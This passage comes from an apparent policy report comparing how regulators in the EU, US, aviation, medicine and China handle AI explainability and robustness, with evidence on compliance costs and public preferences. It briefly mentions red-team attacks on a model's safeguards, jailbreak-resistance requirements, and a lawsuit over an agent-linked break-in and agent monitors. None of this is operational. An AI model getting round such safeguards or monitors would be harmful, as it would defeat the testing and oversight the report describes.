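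Recalls suggest that some problems get past the review. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of clearance. The recalled devices had often reached the market without clinical validation. The link between missing validation and recalls is a correlation, and a recall may involve a minor software fault, but the finding supports asking for tests at several hospitals before sale.

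### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest reliability standards of these industries. Regulators expect a fault that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish this because, by the rule used earlier for rare failures, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers therefore also have to show how they designed the system, traced each part to a requirement and planned for faults.

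A neural network doesn't fit this method easily, because nobody writes its individual rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a solution in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, which it published in November 2025 after several years of preparatory papers. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

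A company seeking approval for a camera system that helps pilots find the runway would first define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as altitude, weather and light. It would then have to show that its training data cover those conditions and that the trained model stays stable when inputs change slightly or are abnormal. The system would also need to detect when it had left its permitted conditions, for example in thick fog, so that the crew could stop relying on it.

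EASA distinguishes explanations for pilots from those for engineers and accident investigators. Pilots need information they can understand in the time available, such as the system's estimate of where the runway is and whether the system is still reliable. Engineers and investigators need more detail and have more time, so the company would have to record enough data for them to reconstruct what happened. This distinction fits the experiments with doctors, who got little help from heat maps while making a diagnosis. Neither group necessarily receives a complete account of the network's calculations.

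The design around the model can provide some of the reliability. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, they should both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two networks trained on similar pictures might make the same mistake in the same fog, so the manufacturer would have to show that they are independent. EASA's requirements are still a proposal, and there is no compliance record yet. Once they apply, a company that doesn't meet them will not get its system certified.

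### The European Union

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that supplies the score as well as on the lender.

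The court explained what this information should include in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company had to explain clearly how it had used the person's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might do this by showing how different data would have changed the result. A European applicant who is refused may therefore be able to find out what would have changed the decision, which an American lender doesn't have to disclose. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data-protection authority has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

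The AI Act (2024) adds requirements for the system itself. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", along with AI for purposes such as recruitment. Three of its articles bear most directly on interpretability and robustness:

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must give its tested accuracy and robustness, and known circumstances that could affect them.
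- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where relevant, this includes defences against people who tamper with training data or choose inputs to cause mistakes.
- Article 86 lets a person who has suffered a significant adverse decision ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

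None of these articles requires an inherently interpretable model. A bank could probably satisfy Article 13 with an opaque model and good post-hoc explanations, though it would have to know their limits.

Article 15 does not define "appropriate", so a provider cannot tell from it whether a credit model that caught only half of bad loans under attack would be good enough. Technical standards should eventually provide tests, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard will be presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline and have not finished the standards.

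That delay was one reason for the 2026 amendments to the act. The requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The amendments postponed the definition of a high-risk system, on which Article 86 depends, though they did not directly postpone the article itself. The new right to an explanation will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027, but the GDPR right already applies.

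When the rules take effect, a credit-scoring AI system will legally have to meet Article 15 before it can be put on the market. Its provider will assess whether it does, normally without needing approval from a regulator or an outside inspector. Authorities can investigate later, order a company to withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

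General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that companies can use to show compliance. Most of the leading American developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. For the most powerful models, that chapter requires evaluations before release, including adversarial testing, and safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. It also requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Companies must document a model's design and training, but they don't have to explain its internal workings. The code mentions transparency in a model's written reasoning only as an example of a new safeguard companies might use.

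The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers do not need permission to release a model.

### Frontier AI in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent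 risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of robustness and does not require interpretability research. Each company writes its own framework and can be penalized for breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. A company can make such complaints less likely by promising less, so the law depends partly on public pressure to keep the frameworks ambitious.

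The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, compared with the 3% that the EU can impose. Damage to its reputation would probably cost such a company more than the $1 million penalty.

New York came closer to making market access conditional on safety. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

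The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are carrying out the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 and have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might be expected to apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The accord could become a useful inspection system, but a company that withdrew would keep the right to sell its models.

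On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A win for the state could give other developers a strong reason to test how their agents behave and to keep their monitors running. But the suit came four months after the attack and may take years to resolve. It may also be hard to prove what happened without a runnable copy of the main model involved.

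### Which rules control access to the market

| Rule | Interpretability or explainability | Robustness | Who decides before sale or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Accurate main reasons for each refusal | No requirement | The lender |
| Canadian guideline (from May 2027) | A level suited to the model's use | Independent review and monitoring | The bank or insurer |
| FDA device rules | No general requirement | Evidence of performance, often from stored data | The FDA |
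| EASA proposal | Explanations for users, engineers and investigators | Stability and safe behaviour in abnormal conditions | EASA |
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Output that deployers can interpret | An "appropriate" level, including against attack | The provider, for credit scoring |
| EU code for the most powerful models | Documentation, without an account of internal workings | Adversarial tests and safeguards that withstand attack | The developer |
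| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No requirement | Whatever the company's published plan promises | The developer |
| White House Accord | No known requirement | Internal controls, with standards still to come | The developer |

In medicine and aviation, a regulator checks performance before sale, so companies must show robustness to enter the market, but only to the extent that the tests cover changed conditions. The FDA's evidence often covers those conditions poorly. EASA's proposal is the only one in the table that would combine a regulator's approval with specific requirements for both explainability and robustness. The EU's high-risk rules will make both a legal condition of sale, but most providers outside regulated products will certify their own compliance. In the United States, the law requires companies with frontier models to make disclosures and follow their own plans.

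US credit law is harder to classify because no official has to approve a credit model, but a lender may lawfully use one to refuse people only if it can accurately identify the reasons for each refusal. In that sense, explainability has been a condition of deployment in American lending for decades, though a lender that ignores it risks only being caught later. None of these regimes requires mechanistic interpretability before a product can be sold.

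## What regulation has done to cost and innovation

Opponents of stricter rules argue that compliance costs too much, keeps new products off the market and lets foreign companies get ahead. Researchers have measured such effects mostly for rules about other products, such as phone apps and medical devices, while for AI they mainly have forecasts.

### What the AI Act might cost

The most quoted forecasts come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies did the work in 2020, before the Commission proposed the law. They assumed an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting the law's five sets of requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost.

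Robustness and accuracy accounted for €10,733 of this. This covered about €2,500 of staff time, €5,000 for outside security testers and €3,200 for 5% of a data scientist's time for a year. That might be enough for a simple credit model, but not for a chatbot. The 74 hours that one contractor spent attacking Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards would have cost €14,800 at the study's rate of €200 an hour. Most of the experts at the study's own workshop also considered its staff rate of €32 an hour too low for AI specialists.

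The Commission's impact assessment used a much lower figure, €6,000 to €7,000 per application, which appears in a summary table alongside the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, point out that the Commission left out some categories of cost. It excluded robustness on the grounds that companies have to make sure their products work anyway. But the argument for a robustness rule is that many companies do too little. Those companies would have to pay to comply, while a company that already tests its system against attack would pay almost nothing extra and hardly change what it does.

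Critics made the opposite mistake. A paper by the Center for Data Innovation, published by its parent organisation, ITIF (2021), put the cost at more than €30 billion by 2025. That is roughly 17% of the €182 billion that Europe would invest in AI from 2021 to 2025 under the contractors' higher forecast. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and that companies already do part of the work. With both corrections, the study's tables give about €2.4 billion over the same five years, or €4.4 billion if every high-risk system also needs a certificate.

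The 10% was an assumption, and the critics were right that much depends on it. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) that the law defined high-risk systems much more broadly. If the true share were 30%, the €2.4 billion would become €7.3 billion. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, defended a second figure, of up to €400,000 for a small business, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That figure included the cost of setting up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing and checking products. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one. That may be true of a medical device maker, but a start-up could well have no such system.

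### Who bears the fixed cost

For a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system, the contractors estimated a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 to bring one product to market. This includes outside audits, which a provider of credit-scoring systems will not normally need because the law as passed allows it to assess itself. Without the audits and outside reviews, the estimate falls to about €156,000 to €231,000. The table assumes that the small firm has revenue of €5 million and that a frontier company must spend 100 times the small firm's highest estimate.

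| Company | Revenue | First-year cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, outside audits | €5 million | €216,000 to €319,000 | 4.3% to 6.4% |
| Small firm, self-assessment | €5 million | €156,000 to €231,000 | 3.1% to 4.6% |
| Frontier company | €50 billion | €31.9 million | 0.06% |

In later years the self-assessing firm would pay about €62,000, or 1.2% of its revenue, mostly for one person to run the system. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a firm of this size. The lower figure is about the same as the contractors' highest.

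None of these sums includes the cost of delayed market entry, which the contractors acknowledged was major but did not estimate. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School estimated it for medical devices. According to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern found that the first device of a new kind spends about 34% longer in the approval process than the first one to follow it, at a cost of 7% of its expected lifetime revenue. For a product expected to earn €10 million, that would be €700,000, more than twice the highest estimate for the small firm. Stern also found that smaller developers were less likely to go first, and suggested that regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing timely guidance. Providers that assess themselves don't have to wait for an inspector, but they still need to know what to assess.

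### The savings claimed for the amendments

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the AI Act amendments proposed by the Commission in November 2025 would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The estimate covers the proposal, not the text that legislators adopted in 2026. At least half of the savings, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to train their staff in AI. Commission staff assumed that 222,750 companies would each save €1,000. Simpler documents for mid-sized companies would save only €2.5 million. Eunews (2025) attributed at least €225 million to simpler documentation, which is about the sum of the training and documentation savings. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, for a whole package of digital laws.

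The part most relevant to robustness is the €68 million to €204 million a year that companies would save by not having to comply before technical standards exist. Commission staff asked companies how much the lack of standards would raise their costs, and used an average of 34%. But about 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are all counted as expecting no increase. Among those who answered, the average is about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year. Neither average is very reliable, because the companies surveyed have an interest in the answer. Still, a demand for "appropriate" robustness probably costs more to meet when nobody has defined that term.

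### Data protection and missing apps

Compliance costs do the most damage when they keep products off the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They report that the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, caused about a third of available apps to disappear when it took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

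The loss depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they could, a new cost would mostly deter apps that were going to fail. If they can't, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of successful ones.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and overestimated the law's effect on exits, because other changes in Google's store might better explain why so many apps vanished. A control group would be hard to find, because the law covers any app offered to Europeans, wherever its developer is based. The estimate of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of privacy, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* notes that apps became less intrusive.

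In a 2018 working paper on the GDPR and venture investment, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology firms in the EU with those in the United States, before and after the law took effect. The number of deals per week for EU firms fell by about 18% relative to American firms, and the size of the average deal fell by about 40%. The study covered only the first few months. Some investors may have moved their money from Europe to America, which would make the gap larger than Europe's actual loss.

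The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the effects of an AI rule. It restricted a source of income, advertising that uses personal data, whereas a robustness test only adds a cost. Many apps also earn almost nothing, so even a small cost can force them to close. A company that sells credit models to banks can bear such a cost much more easily. Small developers who build cheap products on somebody else's language model are more like the app makers, especially if each of them had to pay for separate tests.

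### What happened when medical devices got lighter rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) provides better evidence on approval before sale. The FDA puts each type of medical device in one of three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, Class II devices usually have to be equivalent to an existing product, and makers of Class I devices generally just register. Rogers cites a survey of mostly young companies in which the average cost was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II, far more than any estimate for a single system under the AI Act. The FDA occasionally moves a whole type of device down a class, and Rogers compared these types, before and after the change, with similar types that stayed in their class.

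| Outcome | From Class III to II | From Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140% to 337% | Up about 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms | Up 600% in applications to the FDA | Up 72% in patent records |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No clear change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

Some of the percentages are large because the starting numbers were tiny. Before the change, one new firm applied to sell a given type of Class III device about every ten years, so an increase of 600% means roughly one extra firm every 20 months. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, summarised an earlier version of the study in absolute terms, as 15 more patents a year on a base of 8 and 2.3 more new devices on a base of 0.5. The fall in prices is also less certain than it looks, because Rogers,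 using a language model, could link only 15 of the device types moved to Class I to particular medical procedures. When human experts made the links instead, the estimated fall was about 13%.

Rogers attributes the surprising improvement in safety to lawsuits. A company that had met the FDA's requirements could often use this as a defence in court. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved more at large companies than at small ones, which can escape damages through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA lifted requirements for a group of devices whose makers already lacked this defence, and safety did not change.

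This is good evidence for relying on liability rather than approval, as David Sacks would. But liability would be a weaker substitute for an approval test when a model wrongly refuses loans, because the applicants probably don't know that the model was wrong.

The FDA also chose to move established types of device with good safety records. Rogers found that moving a type from Class III to Class II tended to make safety worse if the type had been on the market for less than about 30 years, and better if it had been there longer. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. The reason for this pattern is that it is safer to drop a test once people know how a product fails. That reason might apply to AI, though the specific ages would not. Lenders have used scorecards for decades and know many of their weaknesses, but AI agents are new and their developers are still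 discovering how they fail.

### Rules that led to inventions

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer tested a weaker version in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), using data on American manufacturing. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its spending on research later rose by about 1.5%. They found no clear increase in patents, so the extra research may not have led to more inventions.

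The form of a rule also affects what people invent. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), David Popp studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal power plants. Before 1990, new American plants had to install scrubbers that removed a fixed share of the gas, typically 90%. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since nobody gained from doing better than the rule required. The 1990 law let plants trade permits to pollute, so each extra tonne removed was worth money, and inventors began to improve removal too.

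An AI rule could have the same fault. If the law allowed attacks to succeed 10% of the time, a provider at 9% would have no legal reason to reach 1%, and might look for a cheaper way to stay at 9%. Publishing every product's score would give providers a reason to keep improving, as long as buyers cared about the difference.

A rule can work even when the technology it needs is unfinished. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years, and the industry protested that it had no way to do so. Regulators had to postpone the deadlines, and carmakers did not meet the full standards until the 1980s, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The law could make carmakers move faster because anyone could measure the pollution from an exhaust pipe, whatever device the company used to reduce it.

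Robustness is fairly similar to exhaust emissions because testers can count successful attacks, although attackers adapt to defences and exhaust fumes don't. Interpretability has no equivalent of the exhaust test, so if a law required a 90% improvement, companies could comply by choosing their own measure and producing more persuasive explanations.

Testing can also enlarge a market by helping buyers learn which products work. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied this effect for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. The United States required more testing than Europe before a company could sell a stent. This raised costs and delayed new products, but it gave doctors better information about which stents to use. In their model, American policy was close to the best balance between these effects, and Europe would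 have gained from more testing.

That is Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, except that a regulator supplies the information. It supports robustness tests for new, high-stakes AI products, provided the tests predict how a product will perform in use. Buyers would gain much less from a compulsory interpretability report, because nobody yet knows how well such reports predict failures.

### Do strict rules help foreign rivals?

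Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argues in a report quoted by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) that excessive regulation can make EU companies less competitive. However, the AI Act applies to systems sold in Europe wherever the provider is based, including the United States. Any advantage comes from size, since a larger company spreads the same fixed compliance cost over more sales.

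Foreign companies may also withhold products from Europe. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after objections from data-protection regulators and released a version in March 2025. A month later, its licence for the Llama 4 models excluded companies based in the EU. These decisions delayed features for European users and kept European developers from building on a free model that their competitors could use.

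But the delays so far mainly involve privacy and competition law, and none of these companies was avoiding a robustness test or a duty to explain decisions. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so they have had little chance to delay products directly. Companies might hold back products when the rules take effect, so regulators should record which products arrive late and why.

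China, the rival that critics of regulation mention most, also sets conditions for market access. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Technical guidance from 2024 tells companies to test whether their models refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer. Officials had registered 346 services by March 2025.

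Much of this is political censorship, and no democracy should copy it. But Chinese companies have produced strong models under these rules, including GLM-5.2. They might have advanced faster without the rules, and the rules do not cover research or models that a company never offers to the public in China. Still, their progress shows that a country can test products before launch and remain competitive.

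For many years, Europe regulated medical devices more leniently than the United States. Rogers notes that this let companies bring devices already approved in Europe to the United States once American rules relaxed. Lenient rules can attract early launches, but Grennan and Town's results suggest that European patients would have been better off with more testing.

### Ways to lower the cost

Governments can exempt small companies or ask less of them. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* describes the 2025 proposal to extend some privileges to companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. The Commission's staff expected simpler documents to save each affected company about €2,000, roughly 0.001% of revenue for the largest of them. Exempting much smaller firms from whole requirements would save them more. But a firm with 50 employees can sell a credit model used to assess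 millions of people, and liability controls small firms least. Rogers suggests requiring small device makers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their products. Small AI providers could carry such insurance too, if insurers can learn to price the risk.

Sharing test results could also reduce costs. Suppose 40 banks use the same credit model. If each bank paid €10,733 to test it, they would spend about €429,000 in total. If the provider paid for the main tests once and each bank spent €2,000 checking the model with its own applicants, the total would be about €91,000. The banks would still need these local checks because robustness varies with the setting.

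Regulators can also wait to enforce a requirement until a technical standard exists. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which represent AI companies and investors, interviewed 23 European AI providers about the coming standards. *Making digital regulation work* warns that badly designed standards could lock companies into expensive compliance work for years. Waiting allows time to write better standards, but it also rewards companies for delaying them, since company experts help write them. The Commission's proposal therefore set a final date on which the rules would apply whether or not the standards were ready. A final date would suit robustness, for which attack tests already exist, but it would do little for interpretability if researchers still had no reliable method by then.

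A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under a regulator's supervision before it has to meet every rule. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, found that firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital than similar firms outside it. The study measured funding rather than safety. The regulator also chose which firms entered, which could bias the comparison, though comparing earlier entrants with later ones reduces that problem. A sandbox suits unfinished technology better than a fixed standard does, because the regulator and the company can learn together what an explanation or an attack test is useful for.

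Finally, a government can license and inspect private evaluators that compete with one another. Amodei offers this as an alternative to a government testing agency. Competition could make testing faster and cheaper, but if companies choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators may compete by being lenient.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

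A regulator could organise robustness testing in the same way, since a second team can rerun an attack. Interpretability findings are harder to confirm, so the regulator could not easily tell a lenient evaluator from one who had made a mistake.

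## What people say and choose in surveys and simulated markets

Making AI more explainable or robust costs money, so it matters how much people want it. Customer pressure depends entirely on whether buyers want these qualities, since a provider gains nothing from a quality they ignore. Researchers have studied this demand through surveys, citizens' juries and a simulated market, and the results depend heavily on what people had to give up.

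### Explanations alone and against accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants from the United States and Britain. Despite the title, the questions were mostly about "explainable" AI, so the results are better evidence of attitudes towards explainability than towards interpretability.

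In the first three studies, people rated how important explainability was for various real uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5 with "moderately important" at 3. They were told to assume that the AI was accurate. The average rating in representative samples was 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain. Ratings varied a lot with the use. In the first study, the median was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photos. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person.

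A fourth study varied the stakes and scarcity while keeping the AI's use the same. For example, an AI might allocate a plentiful or very limited supply of vaccines against a mild or deadly flu. High stakes raised the rated importance of explainability by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. In the fifth study, people rated how much explainability mattered for AI models that were between 60% and 90% accurate. The rating stayed above 3.7 at every accuracy level and was only slightly lower for the more accurate models.

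None of these answers required participants to give anything up. In the last two studies, they had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between two imaginary systems, one "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and the other "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The midpoint was 0, and positions closer to the accurate system were negative. In the larger study, 1,344 Americans each answered for five uses, including hiring and insurance claims, and the average was −0.32. The preference for accuracy was slightly stronger when stakes were high or resources were scarce.

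High stakes made people value explanations more, but also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. These findings are compatible, because a patient with a dangerous disease may care more than usual about the reasons for a diagnosis and care even more that the diagnosis is right.

The preference for accuracy was also mild. The average answer was less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, about four in ten would have favored explainability.

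The slider favours accuracy from the start, because hardly anybody wants a system that is never right, however explainable it is. It also doesn't specify how much explanation is lost for a given gain in accuracy. A position just on the accurate side of the middle could mean giving up a little explanation for a lot of accuracy, or a lot of explanation for a little accuracy. A bank whose readable model is 2 percentage points less accurate therefore could not learn from this study whether its applicants would accept the loss. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", which may have made it sound more attractive. They also told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable, which is true for some tasks and not for others.

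### Two British juries

A citizens' jury gives ordinary people time to learn about a question before they answer it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries of 18 people, in Manchester and Coventry, that each met for five days in February 2019. Jurors questioned expert witnesses and then voted on which of three systems an organisation should use in each of four situations.

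| System | Stroke diagnosis | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest two explanations for this pattern, which the stakes cannot account for because they are high in both criminal justice and medicine. One is whether the person affected could use the information. Jurors heard that stroke patients seldom ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis, whereas a rejected job applicant could use the reasons to do better next time, and an offender could use them in rehabilitation.

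The other is whether "accurate" had a definite meaning. A transplanted kidney either works or fails, but jurors doubted that a job vacancy has one best candidate, and some thought the data about offenders too subjective for accuracy to matter much. If a system's accuracy means agreement with biased past decisions, there is less reason to give up explanations to get it.

A refused loan looks more like the recruitment case than the stroke case on both counts. The applicant can act on the reasons, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The juries did not consider lending, though, so this is a guess about how they would have voted.

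With only 36 jurors, the exact shares mean little. In the recruitment case, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three. The witnesses may also have influenced the result. Those in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other two cases the jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from anyone a system might reject. van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should differ between fields. The juries' findings informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions.

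### Why Danes seemed to disagree

A Danish survey on health care appears to contradict the juries. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,027 adults to imagine that a hospital would use AI to diagnose or treat them. On each of 12 screens, respondents chose one of three systems or none. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers inferred the weight of each from the choices. Keeping a doctor responsible for the decision carried 46.8% of the total weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%.

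Performance ranked so low partly because of the options the survey offered. A feature's weight depends on the gap in value between its best and worst versions. Explanations ranged from as good as a doctor's to none, a gap of 1.94 on the survey's scale. Performance ranged only from "equally good" as a doctor to "significantly better", a gap of 0.59. If the survey had included systems worse than doctors, and the Danes had disliked them enough to widen the performance gap beyond 1.94, performance would have outranked explanation even though people's preferences were the same. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that such an option would probably have changed the weights, but they left it out because they did not expect hospitals to use such systems.

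The survey's values can also be added up for whole systems, which allows a closer comparison with the juries:

| System | Value of performance | Value of explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a doctor, explained as well as a doctor's decision | −0.32 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| As good as a doctor, explained less well | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| Significantly better than a doctor, no explanation | 0.27 | −0.84 | −0.57 |

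The last two rows resemble the choice between the jurors' second and third systems. Their totals are almost equal, so the Danes would have split about evenly, while the jurors preferred the unexplained system by 31 to 5 for strokes and 33 to 2 for kidneys. The two groups still disagree, but much less than it appears from the headline weights. The first row describes an option the jurors were never offered. A person with average Danish values would pick it over the unexplained system about 80% of the time, according to the formula usually used in such surveys.

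Some of the remaining difference probably comes from what people knew. The jurors spent days discussing lives saved and kidneys wasted. The Danes read a short introduction saying that AI can make errors, treat patients unjustly and be hard to explain. The phrase "significantly better" also does not convey how many patients would benefit. Respondents who wanted a doctor to take responsibility may also have assumed that the doctor would need to know the AI's reasons.

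A company or a campaign group could therefore get the answer it wants by choosing which options to include. A government that commissions such a survey should tell respondents the measured accuracy of real products and show them the explanations those products give. All three studies collected their data before chatbots became common, so attitudes may have changed.

### A simulated market

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, paid people according to how well they chose in an experiment based on Akerlof's market for lemons. Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a mark on the skin was cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

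Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. New systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it. The groups also received different information:

- Some saw only the systems' names.
- Others saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones.
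- One group of 30 people, with nine bad systems in ten, saw both the accuracy score and a score for data quality. Together these identified the good system with certainty.

A bad system with a high score did well in tests but lacked robustness, so it would fail on unfamiliar data. GLM-5.2 is a milder example from the real market. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a public test but fell far behind on a private one.

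Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of the accuracy score to a buyer. Suppose six of the ten systems are bad. A system picked at random has a 40% chance of being good. If it has a high score, the chance becomes

(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

Six systems have high scores, and four of those are good. A system picked at random is right 45% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15), and one with a high score is right 65% of the time. Based on earlier research, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone are right about 55% of the time. A typical participant therefore loses an average of 3 coins per decision by delegating to a random system but gains 3 by delegating to one with a high score, so even an incomplete label is enough to make the AI worth using.

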